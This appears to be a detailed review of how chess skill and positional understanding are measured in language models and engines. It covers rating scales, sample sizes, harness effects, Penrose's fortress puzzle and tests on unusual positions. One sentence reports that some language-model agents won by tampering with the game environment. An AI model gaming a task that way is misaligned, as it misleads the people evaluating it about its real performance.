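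None of these players had a rating, so the team estimated all eleven ratings at once. Their method gives each model a positive strength γ and predicts that model i will score γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ) against model j. Setting R = 400 × log₁₀ γ turns this into the Elo formula. Doubling every γ would not change the predictions, so the team fixed the scale by setting the rating of the lowest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to 0. On this scale, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was rated 1325, Gemini 3 Flash Preview 1297, o3 1009, GPT-5.2 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 236.

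The models all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, which raised the question of whether the ranking depended on it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a second tournament in which games began from 20 popular openings of one move by each side. The two Gemini models swapped places, ten points apart, and the rest of the order stayed the same. When the team evaluated the games with Stockfish, they found that the models were roughly level in the opening and drew apart in the middle of the game. (Success at chess did not carry over to poker, where Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost money and GPT-5.2 won the most.)

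Kolasani and colleagues first tested whether models from 2025 and earlier could beat the random player. Their harness lets a model look at the board, ask for a list of legal moves or make a move. It gives no record of earlier moves and declares a draw after 100 moves by each side. The 29 models without special training for reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average, compared with 45.4% for the 15 reasoning models. One of the better non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-Max, drew 96.7% of its games and won none. Its games lasted 197 half-moves on average, close to the limit of 200. A draw here mostly means that the model could not checkmate an opponent who was moving at random, whereas a draw usually suggests that two players are well matched.

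The highest ratings come from a Princeton University study, *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026). The researchers tested three general models at high reasoning effort to compare them with QUEEN, their own model that explains its moves. On a scale they tied to Lichess ratings, Gemini-3.1-Pro reached 2201, GPT-5.6-Sol 2071 and the smaller GPT-5.6-Luna 1822. The median grandmaster has a Lichess blitz rating of 2730, and the median FIDE Master, a title two steps lower, has 2470. If the scale is accurate, Gemini-3.1-Pro would score about 4.5% of the points against the median grandmaster.

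| Source | What fixes the scale | Opponents | Games per model | Ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | lowest model set to 0 | ten other language models | 400 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview 1325, o3 1009, GPT-5.2 933 |
| Kolasani and colleagues | chess.com estimates for Dragon 1 | one to six levels of Dragon 1 | at least 33 | o3 (low effort) 758 |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Lichess ratings of Leela networks | eight engine settings | 32 | Gemini-3.1-Pro 2201, GPT-5.6-Sol 2071 |

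### Why the scales do not line up

The table's ratings come from different scales, so the 876-point difference between Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1 should not be read as a gain. Converting one scale into another requires players who competed on both under the same conditions. o3 has a rating on each of the first two scales, but it played at different effort settings, with different harnesses and against different kinds of opponent, so its two ratings do not show how far apart those scales are. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also played their models against several levels of Stockfish to get an approximate link to engine ratings, but they warn that the link is less reliable for models outside the range of those levels.

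Ratings can differ between scales even when the scales share a reference point. The website leaderboard also uses Lichess ratings, though for slow games. It rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2178, close to the Princeton figure, but GPT-5.6-Sol at 1587, both at high reasoning effort. The gap between the two models is 130 points at Princeton and 591 on the website. Shifting either scale would not remove this difference, because it would change both models' ratings equally. The site lists no author, and its ratings for these two models are based on 18 and 23 games, so I would not prefer its figures to Princeton's.

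 They do show how much can change between two set-ups that both claim to measure the same thing.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives newer Game Arena ratings for 39 models, again with the lowest at 0. In chess, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1648, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 1437 and Gemini 4 Argon with 1372. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Fable 5.2 both have 1315, and GPT-5.5 has 1245. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rating is ten points below its predecessor's in the earlier tournament, but this does not mean that it plays worse, because the pool of models is different.

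GPT-5.5 is 70 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in this table, but more than 1,500 points behind at every reasoning setting on *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*. A discrepancy that large between the two gaps is hard to attribute to luck, but we can't tell from the ratings alone which part of the set-up causes it.

Specialised engines have their own rating lists. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, from a list based on engines' games against each other. Both would easily beat any of the language models. But because the lists are separate, subtracting a language model's 2201 from Stockfish's 3652 would not give a meaningful estimate of the gap in strength.

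### How much 32 games can settle

Suppose a player scores close to 50% in 32 games without draws. Chance alone gives that score a standard error of √(0.25/32), or 0.088. To convert this into rating points, we divide by the slope of the Elo curve, which is E(1 − E) × ln(10)/400, where E is the expected score. At an even score the slope is 0.00144 per point, so the standard error is 61 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 120 points in each direction. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, to 68 points after 100 games and 34 after 400.

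The gap between two such players' ratings includes the error in each rating. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is 61 × √2, or about 87 points, and its 95% interval is about ±170. A measured gap of 130 is then compatible with a true gap anywhere from −40 to 300, so the lower-rated player may be the stronger one.

The Princeton ratings are probably less certain than this, because most of the opponents were much stronger than the models. The information a game provides is proportional to E(1 − E), where E is a player's expected score. This is 0.25 between equals but only 0.08 when one side is rated 400 points higher. For the eight opponents, rated from 1978 to 2865, the formula gives an interval of about ±175 for both Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol, and about ±250 for the gap between them. A player rated 2201 should score 10.3 points out of 32 against these engines,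 and a player rated 2071 should score 7.5, a difference of less than three wins.

Draws would narrow these intervals somewhat. If half the games in the even example ended in draws, ±120 would become ±85. Repeated games would widen them, since a second game that follows the same line adds little new information. Bhaskar and colleagues started all their games from just two openings. Kolasani and colleagues checked for repetition by playing 1,000 games between Dragon's two lowest levels, and found that game length and the material on the board varied considerably.

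More games would help, but Bhaskar and colleagues note that one game with GPT-5.6-Sol often costs more than $15. To save money, Plomecka and colleagues use a scheduler that lowers the target number of games for a pair of models once the estimated confidence in which is stronger passes 95%. This avoided about 62% of the planned games across ten types of game, including chess. It is a sensible way to rank models but less suited to measuring the gaps between them, because the scheduler may stop as soon as it is clear which model is stronger.

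The choice of zero also affects the published intervals. DeepSeek V3.2 has an interval from 0 to 0 in the first Game Arena table because Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set its rating to zero. Gemini 3 Pro Preview has an interval from 1217 to 1428, despite its 400 games. Part of that width reflects uncertainty about how far DeepSeek is below the other models, which affects all their ratings together. The difference between o3 and GPT-5.2 may therefore be better established than their overlapping intervals suggest.

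A player that loses every game has no ordinary Elo estimate. Its expected score is above zero at any finite rating, so a lower rating always fits the results better. The small chess model C1-4B lost all 32 of its games at Princeton, so its listed rating of 514 must depend on some additional convention.

### What else goes into a win

Even a precise rating combines several abilities. Four of the eight Princeton opponents were Stockfish with different limits on its search:

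| Positions Stockfish may search | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1978 |
| 100 | 2085 |
| 1,000 | 2597 |
| 3,000 | 2838 |

The only listed difference between these players is the limit on search, which accounts for 860 rating points. The gain comes from searching more positions, so it doesn't show that Stockfish became better at evaluating each one.

The imitation network of Ruoss and colleagues avoids this problem because it does no search during play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* gives its rating in fast games on Lichess as 2895, which is higher than the median grandmaster's. But the network earned that rating against humans, and its rating against other programs on Lichess was 2299, nearly 600 points lower. A gap that large would normally predict a 97% score for the higher-rated player, yet both ratings belong to the same network.

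Several things could produce this gap. People tend to resign hopeless positions, whereas a program may play on until checkmate. That could hurt a network that sees only a FEN, because it may repeat a won position until the game is drawn. A program that searches will also exploit a tactical mistake that a person with little time might miss. If people and programs on Lichess seldom play each other, few games connect the two pools, and their ratings may have drifted apart. The result against humans is good evidence that a network can play very strong fast chess without search, but it does not show that the network would score evenly against engines with similar ratings.

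A language model's results also depend on whether it produces legal moves. In the games against the random player, Kolasani and colleagues found that failures to follow the harness's instructions ended 71.9% of non-reasoning models' games and 24.4% of reasoning models' games. Such a loss may involve no bad chess judgement. In Game Arena, the leading Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five. Most of their retries came in the second half of the game, and a common error was leaving the king in check.

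The effect of illegal moves on a model's results depends on how many attempts the harness allows per move. On *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, GPT-4's first attempt is legal 86.9% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get through 40 moves in 0.4% of games with one attempt per move, and in about 99% with four. Real errors are probably not independent, since a model that gets a bishop's position wrong is likely to repeat the mistake. Even so, allowing more attempts could turn a model that almost always loses through illegal moves into one whose rating mostly reflects its choice of moves.

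The way the harness presents the game can matter just as much. Kolasani and colleagues found that o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, scored 73.3% against the random player at low effort when it had to request the board and the legal moves. It scored 96.7% when the harness put both in the prompt. By the Elo formula, that improvement is worth about 400 points, though the figure is rough because each setting had only 30 games. Grok 3 Mini improved much less, from 61.7% to 71.7%. But it lost more when the list of legal moves was removed and the board format stayed the same, falling from 63.3% to 36.7%, while o4-mini fell from 95% to 86.7%. Because the two models respond so differently to these changes, no single harness would be equally fair to both.

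A model's rating can also vary greatly with its reasoning effort, so its name alone doesn't identify the player. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 1963 at high effort and 623 at medium. It rates GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model that writes no reasoning, at 1643, slightly above GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort. So a newer and generally more capable model may be no better at chess. Some language-model agents have won by interfering with the game environment instead of playing, so a recorded win is not always evidence of chess skill.

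### Deep Blue's match and its odd rook move

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, winning two games, losing one and drawing three. A score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 58 rating points, with a 95% interval of roughly 200 points either way. The match showed that a machine could compete with the world champion, but it was too short to establish which of them was stronger.

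Kasparov won the game with the puzzling rook move that Hsu attributed to a bug. Hsu helped develop Deep Blue, so he was well placed to know what had happened, but he was not a neutral witness. IBM retired Deep Blue after the match, so outsiders could not check his explanation by giving it the position again. The evidence that Kasparov's team took the move for a sign of very deep calculation is weaker, because it concerns private discussions and Klein's book retells the story 25 years later. In a popular version, this misreading also unnerved Kasparov and made him lose the match, but that is speculation about his state of mind.

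If both parts of the story are true, some very strong analysts mistook a malfunction for extraordinary foresight. They had found a line of play that would explain the move, but that did not show that Deep Blue had found it too. A better check would have been to give the machine other positions where a program able to search twenty moves ahead would play a different move from one that searched less deeply.

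## Test positions chosen to reveal understanding

Instead of waiting for a revealing position to arise in a game, testers can choose one whose answer follows from an idea and see whether a program finds it. But a fast enough program may calculate the answer without using the idea, as the programs at the 1989 championship did with Berliner's position.

### Suites of strategic positions

Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec published an early suite of 24 positions in 1982. Some are tactical, so a player can find the answer by calculating. In the others, the best move is a pawn lever, a pawn move that offers an exchange to improve the pawn structure. Two players with the same total can therefore have different strengths, and the separate scores for the two types show the difference.

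The Strategic Test Suite is much larger, with 1,500 positions divided equally among 15 themes. The themes include control of open files (columns without pawns) and how the values of bishops and knights change with the situation. The best move in each position earns 10 points and reasonable alternatives earn fewer, for a maximum of 15,000. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015) used the suite to test an engine of the same name, which had learned its evaluation through self-play. Lai chose the suite because its positions contain no deep tactical lines.

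Before its main training, Giraffe could evaluate positions only by rough piece values, and it scored about 6,000. After about three days of training it scored around 9,500, which Lai took as proof of "a tremendous amount of positional understanding". The improvement shows that Giraffe had learned something beyond material. But the starting score shows that an engine can earn 40% of the points through search, piece values and partial credit, without any knowledge of the 15 themes. Lai warned that comparisons with other engines were less reliable, because the suite is famous and some programmers had probably tuned their engines to it.

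The suite no longer separates strong engines. In *Diversifying AI*, a Google DeepMind study, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) gave engines 20 minutes per move on a version with 1,088 positions. Stockfish 15 scored over 99%, and even Stockfish 8, with its hand-written evaluation, scored 97%. These scores did not surprise the researchers, since the suite's solutions had been checked with Stockfish.

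David, Netanyahu and Wolf (2016), in *DeepChess*, tested a network that takes two positions and picks the one that is better for White. They gave it pairs of nearly identical positions, only one of which had a certain feature, such as an extra piece, a passed pawn or a safer king. They report that the network had learned the piece values easily and also understood the subtler features well, but they don't give the number of pairs or a score.

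Comparing pairs of positions that differ in one feature is a good design, because any change in the network's preference must come from that feature. The test would be more demanding if it included pairs in which the feature should not matter. An engine that gave every passed pawn the same bonus would pass the simple version, even though it would also give the bonus to a pawn that the opponent had permanently blocked.

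### Penrose's position

The best-known test position of this kind is by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. White is to move:

`8/p7/kpP5/qrp1b3/rpP2b2/pP4b1/P3K3/8 w - - 0 1`

White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, worth 33 points to White's 4. But Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns are jammed together on the left side of the board, and none of them can move. The only empty square next to the black king is b7, which White's pawn on c6 guards.

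The three bishops all stand on dark squares, and they can never reach a light square because they move diagonally. White's pawns all stand on light squares, so the bishops can't capture them, and they can't check a king on a light square either. White draws by moving the king from one light square to another and leaving the pawns alone. After 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, either player can claim a draw. A position like this, which the side with more material cannot break down, is called a *fortress*.

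The newly founded Penrose Institute published the position through The Telegraph in March 2017. ChessBase (2017) reported that the institute hoped to scan the brains of the quickest solvers for signs of human insight. According to the announcement, the three bishops force a computer into a search beyond all the computing power on the planet. James Tagg, the institute's director, said the engine Fritz had made three-quarters of a billion calculations and still got the answer wrong. Futility Closet's *black and white 256* (2020) quotes Penrose as explaining that a chess computer assumes a Black win because of the number of pieces and positions.

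The announcement also claimed that White could win. In ChessBase India's *Unique case where humans can still trump computers at chess!*, International Master Sagar Shah reports that he looked for a win for ten minutes and found that White can't force one. Black only has to keep moving the bishops without giving up control of c7. If all the bishops stop guarding c7, White's king can support the pawn on c6 until it becomes a queen, but Black would have to let that happen. Shah found the puzzle unimpressive as chess, though he agreed that engines couldn't see the draw and people could.

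The claim about computing power rests on a confusion between sequences of moves and positions. There are astronomically many ways to move three bishops and a king around, but they keep leading to the same positions. Three bishops can stand on the 32 dark squares in 4,960 ways, the white king has at most 64 squares, and either side may be to move. There are therefore fewer than 635,000 positions, as long as the pawns and bishops stay on the board and White doesn't let Black's other pieces out. In *Penrose Puzzle*, a thread that zenpawn started on the forum TalkChess, the programmer H. G. Muller estimated that a computer could generate a tablebase for three bishops against a king in about a tenth of a second. He blamed the engines' failure on their programming and pointed out that programmers design them to beat other engines.

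### Why the engines reported a Black win

Dann Corbit, one of the creators of the Strategic Test Suite, posted an engine's log in the same thread. At every search depth from 17 to 63 half-moves, the engine put Black ahead by 27.98 pawns. By the end it had examined 592 million positions, many times the number of different arrangements. Other engines gave Black between about 25 and 33 pawns.

These numbers are close to the 29-point difference in material. The search finds no captures by either side, so the evaluation at the end still counts the buried queen and rooks as if they were active. Engines score repeated positions as draws, but Black can arrange the three bishops in so many new ways that it can put off a repetition until after the search stops. The 50-move rule would take effect only after 100 half-moves.

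If this explanation is right, removing bishops should help more than removing material that can't move. Zahavy and colleagues composed variations of the position and recorded how a web version of Stockfish, weaker than the full engine, evaluated them. In some, a rook replaces the queen on a5. All the positions below are draws, and the material figures use the standard piece values.

| Black piece on a5 | Bishops | Black's lead in points | Stockfish's verdict |
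| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen | 3 | 29 | Black wins |
| Queen | 2 | 26 | Black wins |
| Queen | 1 | 23 | draw |
| Rook | 3 | 25 | Black wins |
| Rook | 2 | 22 | Black wins |
| Rook | 1 | 19 | draw |

Zahavy and colleagues suggest that engines may misjudge positions above some threshold of material. The table doesn't fit this explanation well, since Stockfish gets a position with a 23-point lead right and one with a 22-point lead wrong. The number of bishops predicts all six verdicts. Two further variations are harder to explain. With one bishop and three extra black pawns, Stockfish identifies the draw, but with a fourth extra pawn it doesn't. Pawns can also postpone a draw, because each pawn move restarts the 50-move count, so this may be the same problem.

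### Holding a draw without recognising it

Engines that misjudge Penrose's position still play it correctly. White has only seven legal moves, of which the four king moves draw and the three pawn moves lose. A program choosing at random would therefore find a correct first move 57% of the time, but it would almost certainly make a pawn move within 50 turns.

In Corbit's log, the engine selected a rook capture at the shallowest depth, but a king move from the next depth onwards. Another engine, Komodo, found that capturing the rook on b5 allows Black to force checkmate in seven moves. The engine rates being 28 pawns behind as better than being checkmated, so it keeps moving its king. As Datta observes in *CHESS#1244*, a computer will defend the position flawlessly while assessing it as lost. In terms of the five claims, the engine is competent in the position, but its evaluation does not encode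 the fortress.

The wrong evaluation costs points when an engine has to decide whether to enter a fortress. Frederic Friedel, ChessBase's co-founder, offered this position as a better test, with White to move:

`3B4/1r2p3/r2p1p2/bkp1P1p1/1p1P1PPp/p1P4P/PPB1K3/8 w - - 0 1`

To draw, White first gives up the bishop on c2 with 1. Ba4+. After the black king takes it, White advances four pawns in turn, to b3, c4, d5 and e6, each with check. The king retreats and captures the other bishop on d8, and White then pushes the last pawn to f5. The pawns now form a wall across the whole board that Black cannot get through. Losing both bishops increases White's material deficit from 7 points to 13, so an engine that counts material ranks keeping them higher. Friedel (2017), in *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, wrote that engines choose the wrong plan here and lose.

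Recognising a fortress by its appearance has risks too. In Friedel's article, Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who worked with the Deep Blue team, proposes that there is no win if several of the best moves have exactly the same evaluation and it stays stable. A reader replied with a 1981 composition by Paul Lamford in which the side behind an apparently solid wall can break through. Another reader argued that people would probably judge both Lamford's position and a real fortress to be drawn, while an engine would evaluate both as won, so each would be right about one of them. He thought false fortresses were probably more common than real ones, so the engine's mistake would do less harm.

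Illescas had made this mistake himself. In 2006 he composed a study in which White gives up a rook to reach what he thought was a fortress. He later found that Black could decline the rook and bring its own rook into play, so he had to change the position to make the idea work. Human players can judge such positions quickly, but they still have to check the variations.

### DeepMind's Penrose set

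Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 positions, which they call the Penrose set. It contains two positions by Penrose, variations on them, and other blocked positions and fortresses. A program passes if its evaluation after a search is close enough to the correct result (win, draw or loss). Its choice of move doesn't count, so an engine that would hold Penrose's draw can still fail.

"Diversifying AI: Towards Creative Chess with AlphaZero" tests whether a varied team would do better than a single AlphaZero. All ten players on the team share one network, with an extra input that selects the player. Player 0 is rewarded only for winning, while the other nine are also rewarded for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. Together, the ten play as many training games as a single AlphaZero would.

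In the longest test, AlphaZero and the team ran 100 million simulations per position, and the other engines searched for 20 minutes. (Crystal is a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses.)

| Player | Penrose set solved |
| --- | --- |
| Stockfish 8 | 32.2% |
| AlphaZero | 45.3% |
| Team, player 0 alone | 50.3% |
| Team, choosing one player's answer | 49.7% |
| Team, if any player is right | 54.7% |
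| Stockfish 15 | 56.6% |
| Crystal | 58.5% |

The team's best figure corresponds to 29 solved positions, five more than AlphaZero solved, and Zahavy and colleagues report that the team solved both of Penrose's positions. But this counts a position as solved if any of the ten players gets it right, so someone who already knows the solution has to pick the player. When the team had to choose a player without the solution, it did no better than player 0. The varied training produced more correct answers, but the team could not reliably select them.

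The set is also heavily weighted toward draws, which by my count of the published solutions make up 46 of the 53 positions. A program that answered "draw" every time would score 87%, far above every score in the table. The scores show that these engines miss many drawn fortresses, but a high score alone wouldn't show that a program understands them.

In a separate experiment with a smaller training set-up, ordinary AlphaZero solved 3.6% of the set. It scored about 41% with the same set-up elsewhere in the paper. The researchers mention a looser and a stricter margin for a correct evaluation, which may explain the difference. When they started half of AlphaZero's training games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, it solved 96%. After training on 36 randomly chosen positions, it solved 15 of the other 17. This may not show general learning, because the training and test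 positions included variations of the same puzzles, and answering "draw" for every position would probably have done about as well.

A harder test excluded Penrose's 2017 position and its 16 variations from the training, and AlphaZero solved 2 of the 17. Answering "draw" every time would have solved 15, so AlphaZero had not simply learned to do that, but it had not learned a general idea of a fortress either. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is generalising to unfamiliar positions and exploring enough moves during training, and that nothing about these puzzles is beyond computation. AlphaZero's success after direct training supports that last conclusion against Penrose.

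Stockfish also errs in the other direction. In one variation from their comments on individual positions, it evaluates the position as a draw, but White can win with a king march and a few pawn captures. An engine's problem with blocked positions is therefore not just favoring the side with more material.

### A fortress against Stockfish

Composed positions might exaggerate the problem, since few of them would occur in play. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers give an example from a computer tournament. Leela Chess Zero, using one of their transformers, was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. They later gave a position from the game to their largest network, CF-240M. Its policy assigned 92.8% to the king move Kg7, the only move that draws, and its value output gave a 76.3% chance of a draw and a 21.5% chance of a loss.

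Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and rated its own side 7 pawns ahead. Its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, which Monroe and Chalmers equate with a winning probability of over 99%. The network found what Stockfish's search had missed, using only a single evaluation.

They conclude that the network seems to have an understanding of chess more like a human's than that of conventional engines. The comparison with Stockfish is fair for this one position, since the network had the right move and roughly the right evaluation. But the word "understanding" also suggests that the network would respond to whatever makes the fortress hold. To test that, they could have opened a gap in the wall and checked whether the predicted chance of a draw fell. If it had stayed high, the network might only have learned that blocked positions tend to be drawn, which would mislead it in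 a position that only looks like a fortress.

They ran a test like this on another position. Black can advance a pawn to b4 and trap a white rook on b3, partly because White's own pawn on b2 blocks the rook's retreat. The network gave this advance 37%, more than any other move. When they removed the pawn on b2, the figure fell to 4.8% and a rook move ranked highest. The network's estimate of Black's winning chances also fell, from 40% to 17%, even though White now had one pawn fewer. This is much better evidence that the network's choice depends on the trap, though it is still only one pair of positions.

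The network learned from games that an earlier network had played against itself, so it could not have copied the answers from human games. But Monroe and Chalmers chose the fortress from a game in which another of their own networks had already succeeded. Leela did less well in a broader test. Zahavy and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson collected fortresses and altered them by adding or removing pieces. The best Leela network he tried did not solve all of them, even after a million simulations per position. Sometimes it chose the right move but gave the wrong evaluation, much as other engines do in Penrose's position.

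### How much a handful of positions can show

All the fortress tests started with someone looking for positions that engines get wrong. That is a good way to find blind spots, but it can't show how common they are or whether people understand chess better than engines overall. A fair comparison would also need positions that engines solve and people misjudge, which would be easy to find. Randomly generated positions avoid selecting for engine errors, while opponents trained to find weaknesses select for them much more strongly.

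The tests are also small. A score near 50% on 53 positions would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points if the positions were independent, but 17 of them are versions of Penrose's 2017 position. A program that learned to recognise that one pattern could greatly improve its score without getting better at any other fortress.

Programmers can sometimes produce that kind of improvement with one new feature. With two minutes per move, Crystal solved 54% of the Penrose set and Stockfish 15 solved 42%. With 20 minutes, the difference shrank to a single position, so extra search could make up for most of Stockfish's lack of fortress code. *Stockfish NNUE* describes a simpler adjustment that scales the evaluation towards zero as the 50-move limit approaches. An engine's evaluation of a fortress can then move towards a draw without any new information about which pieces are stuck.

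More recent versions of Stockfish have still misjudged fortresses. The Spectator describes a game from April 2025 in which Leela gave up its queen to reach one. Stockfish evaluated the position as essentially a certain win, but its rooks and queen had no way into Black's position. Stockfish still won the match. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, has a new network design and can learn from more than 100 billion positions that Leela has evaluated. Stockfish may have gained some of Leela's knowledge of fortresses this way. Running the new version on the Penrose set could test this.

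Fortresses are rare enough that adding code to detect them may not be worthwhile. Elsewhere in the *Penrose Puzzle* discussion, Corbit wrote that a detection routine would solve Penrose's position in a fraction of a second. But he guessed that it would make an engine weaker overall, presumably because it would leave less time for search in every other position.

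## Performance in positions unlike the training games

The fortress tests used positions that people picked because engines get them wrong. Another way to test a player is to generate positions by a fixed procedure and vary how much they resemble the games it learned from. In every position, a bishop moves diagonally and a king in check must get out of it, so a player that has learned the rules may need more time on a strange board but shouldn't break them more often. A player that has only learned which moves tend to go with which patterns will break the rules more often as those patterns disappear.

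This reasoning works less well for the quality of legal moves, because a strange position may also be hard, and even a player who understands chess well could choose worse moves in it.

### Openings, random moves and scattered pieces

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave language models 500 positions from each of three groups. Each opening position had occurred in at least 1,000 games in a database of strong human play. The random-move positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, so they still look somewhat like openings. For the scattered positions, a program put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. None of the random-move or scattered positions appeared in the database.

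Each model received a position as a FEN and had to return its best move with a short justification. Stockfish then calculated the move's centipawn loss, capped at 1,000. Illegal moves and replies with no readable move counted as a loss of 1,000.

| Model and reasoning setting | Illegal: openings | Illegal: random moves | Illegal: scattered pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
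| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

(The models gave every move in two notations. The GPT-5 rows use coordinate notation, such as e2e4, and the other rows use standard notation. For GPT-5 the choice shifts the rates by a few points at most settings and does not change the pattern.)

Move quality also fell, with GPT-5 at moderate reasoning losing an average of 11.72 centipawns per move in the openings and 298.81 in the scattered positions, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. Part of that increase comes from the penalty for illegal moves. In coordinate notation, its average loss in the scattered positions was 287, or 186 counting only legal moves.

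In one of the scattered positions, White is in check and has a pawn on b7, one step from becoming a queen. Moving the king to b6 escapes the check and wins. GPT-3.5 tried to promote the pawn, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tried to capture something with a knight. Both moves were illegal because they left White in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 escaped the check by capturing on d6, which is legal but gives up the win. The random player used for comparison picked the same move.

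### How much of the drop is difficulty

The engine Leela Chess Zero, with two seconds per position, lost only 3.91 centipawns per move in its best group and 53.73 in its worst, presumably the openings and the scattered positions. That is a 14-fold increase, compared with 25-fold for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. So much of GPT-5's increase might come from the positions themselves. Leela doesn't give a clean measure of difficulty, however, because it learned from games that began in the normal way, and scattered boards are unfamiliar to it as well. (It made no illegal moves, but an engine's software only lets it choose among legal ones.)

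The centipawn scale adds to the problem, because a centipawn matters less when one side is far ahead. Openings are usually balanced, but in the scattered positions one side typically has about five points more material.

Pleiss and colleagues partly correct for this by dividing each model's loss on legal moves by that of a player who moves at random. In the openings, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about a quarter as much as the random player. In the scattered positions, none of the GPT models without extended reasoning beat the random player. Pleiss and colleagues still caution that strange positions may be harder for anyone and that they had no human results for comparison. They regard the illegal moves as more robust evidence, since the rules are no harder in strange positions.

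### What the illegal moves were

Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on scattered boards occur in positions where the player to move is in check. A check rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. The player to move is in check in 54% of the scattered positions, compared with only 3.4% of the random-move positions and 0.4% of the openings.

With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 moved illegally in 21.9% of the scattered positions where it was in check. In the other scattered positions, the lowest rate for any model was 0.9%, which is almost certainly GPT-5's. If so, it made about 59 illegal moves when in check and two otherwise. That is a failure to apply one rule reliably, and it gives little reason to think that the model loses track of how the pieces move. The older GPT-4o had a broader problem. Even excluding every position with a check, its rate of illegal moves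 rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% with scattered pieces.

Claude's 72% has a different complication. The researchers limited its replies to 1,024 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), and 200 of its 500 replies on scattered boards reached the limit. All 200 began with written reasoning, although the prompt asked only for a move and a justification in a fixed format. By my arithmetic, 197 of Claude's 360 "illegal moves" were replies that stopped before giving a legal move. The illegal-move rate among the other 300 replies was still very high, at 54.3%, but those positions may not be typical, since Claude may have written more about difficult positions and so reached the limit more often on them.

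The models also received each position as FEN, a text encoding of the board. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may split the FEN of a strange position into unfamiliar fragments, and they did not test other ways of presenting it. They argue that depending on familiar text is itself a failure to generalise. That may be right, but a model could have learned how the pieces move and still misread where they are.

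### Reasoning at length

With more reasoning, GPT-5's share of legal moves on scattered boards rose from 35% to 87.6% in coordinate notation. It wrote about 3,400 tokens per opening position and 17,000 per scattered one.

Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has already learned. They point out that reasoning cut the average loss by 22.5% per 1,000 tokens in the openings but only 3.8% in the scattered positions. These figures divide the total reduction by the number of tokens in thousands, which makes long reasoning look inefficient however well it works. Since no reduction can exceed 100%, a model that played perfectly after 17,000 tokens of reasoning would score only 5.9%.

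Reasoning raised the ratio of the loss in scattered positions to the loss in openings from about 16 to 25, because the loss in openings became very small. The difference between the two losses shrank from roughly 800 centipawns to under 300.

The study's evidence that progress is slowing has a similar weakness. It compares GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with little or no reasoning, which leaves out one of the main ways newer models improved. The only run with more reasoning used GPT-5, a model from August 2025, at moderate effort. That run therefore does not show that today's models, or even Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, would fail the same way if they could reason at length.

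### Human skill also depends on familiarity

People find strange boards difficult too. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master put about 16 on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. The researchers then shuffled the pieces at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. (The paper thanks Hans Berliner for his "masterful performance as a subject", so the master was presumably the same Berliner whose king-and-pawn position McCarthy later gave to chess programs.)

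Chase and Simon explained the result in terms of chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as a unit. A person can hold only a few units in mind at once, but a master's units contain four or five pieces each. A random board has few familiar groups.

The 1973 study tested only three players on a handful of random boards, and later work softened its conclusion. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest group remembered more of the random boards than the weakest in all but the 1973 study. The advantage was small, about one extra piece for every 400 rating points, compared with five on real positions. Stronger players might do better because they know more chunks, some of which appear on random boards by chance. Masters' better knowledge of the board may also help.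 Similarly, an eye-movement study by Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001), *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, found that experts take in much more of the board at once than weaker players, but only when the position is structured.

This probably matters for choosing moves as well as for memory. Chase and Simon report earlier findings by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot that masters consider about as many possibilities as weaker players but start with better ones. If masters find those moves by recognising patterns, they should lose some of this advantage when the pieces are scattered. A language model whose moves get worse in such positions may therefore be failing in the same way as a human expert who understands chess.

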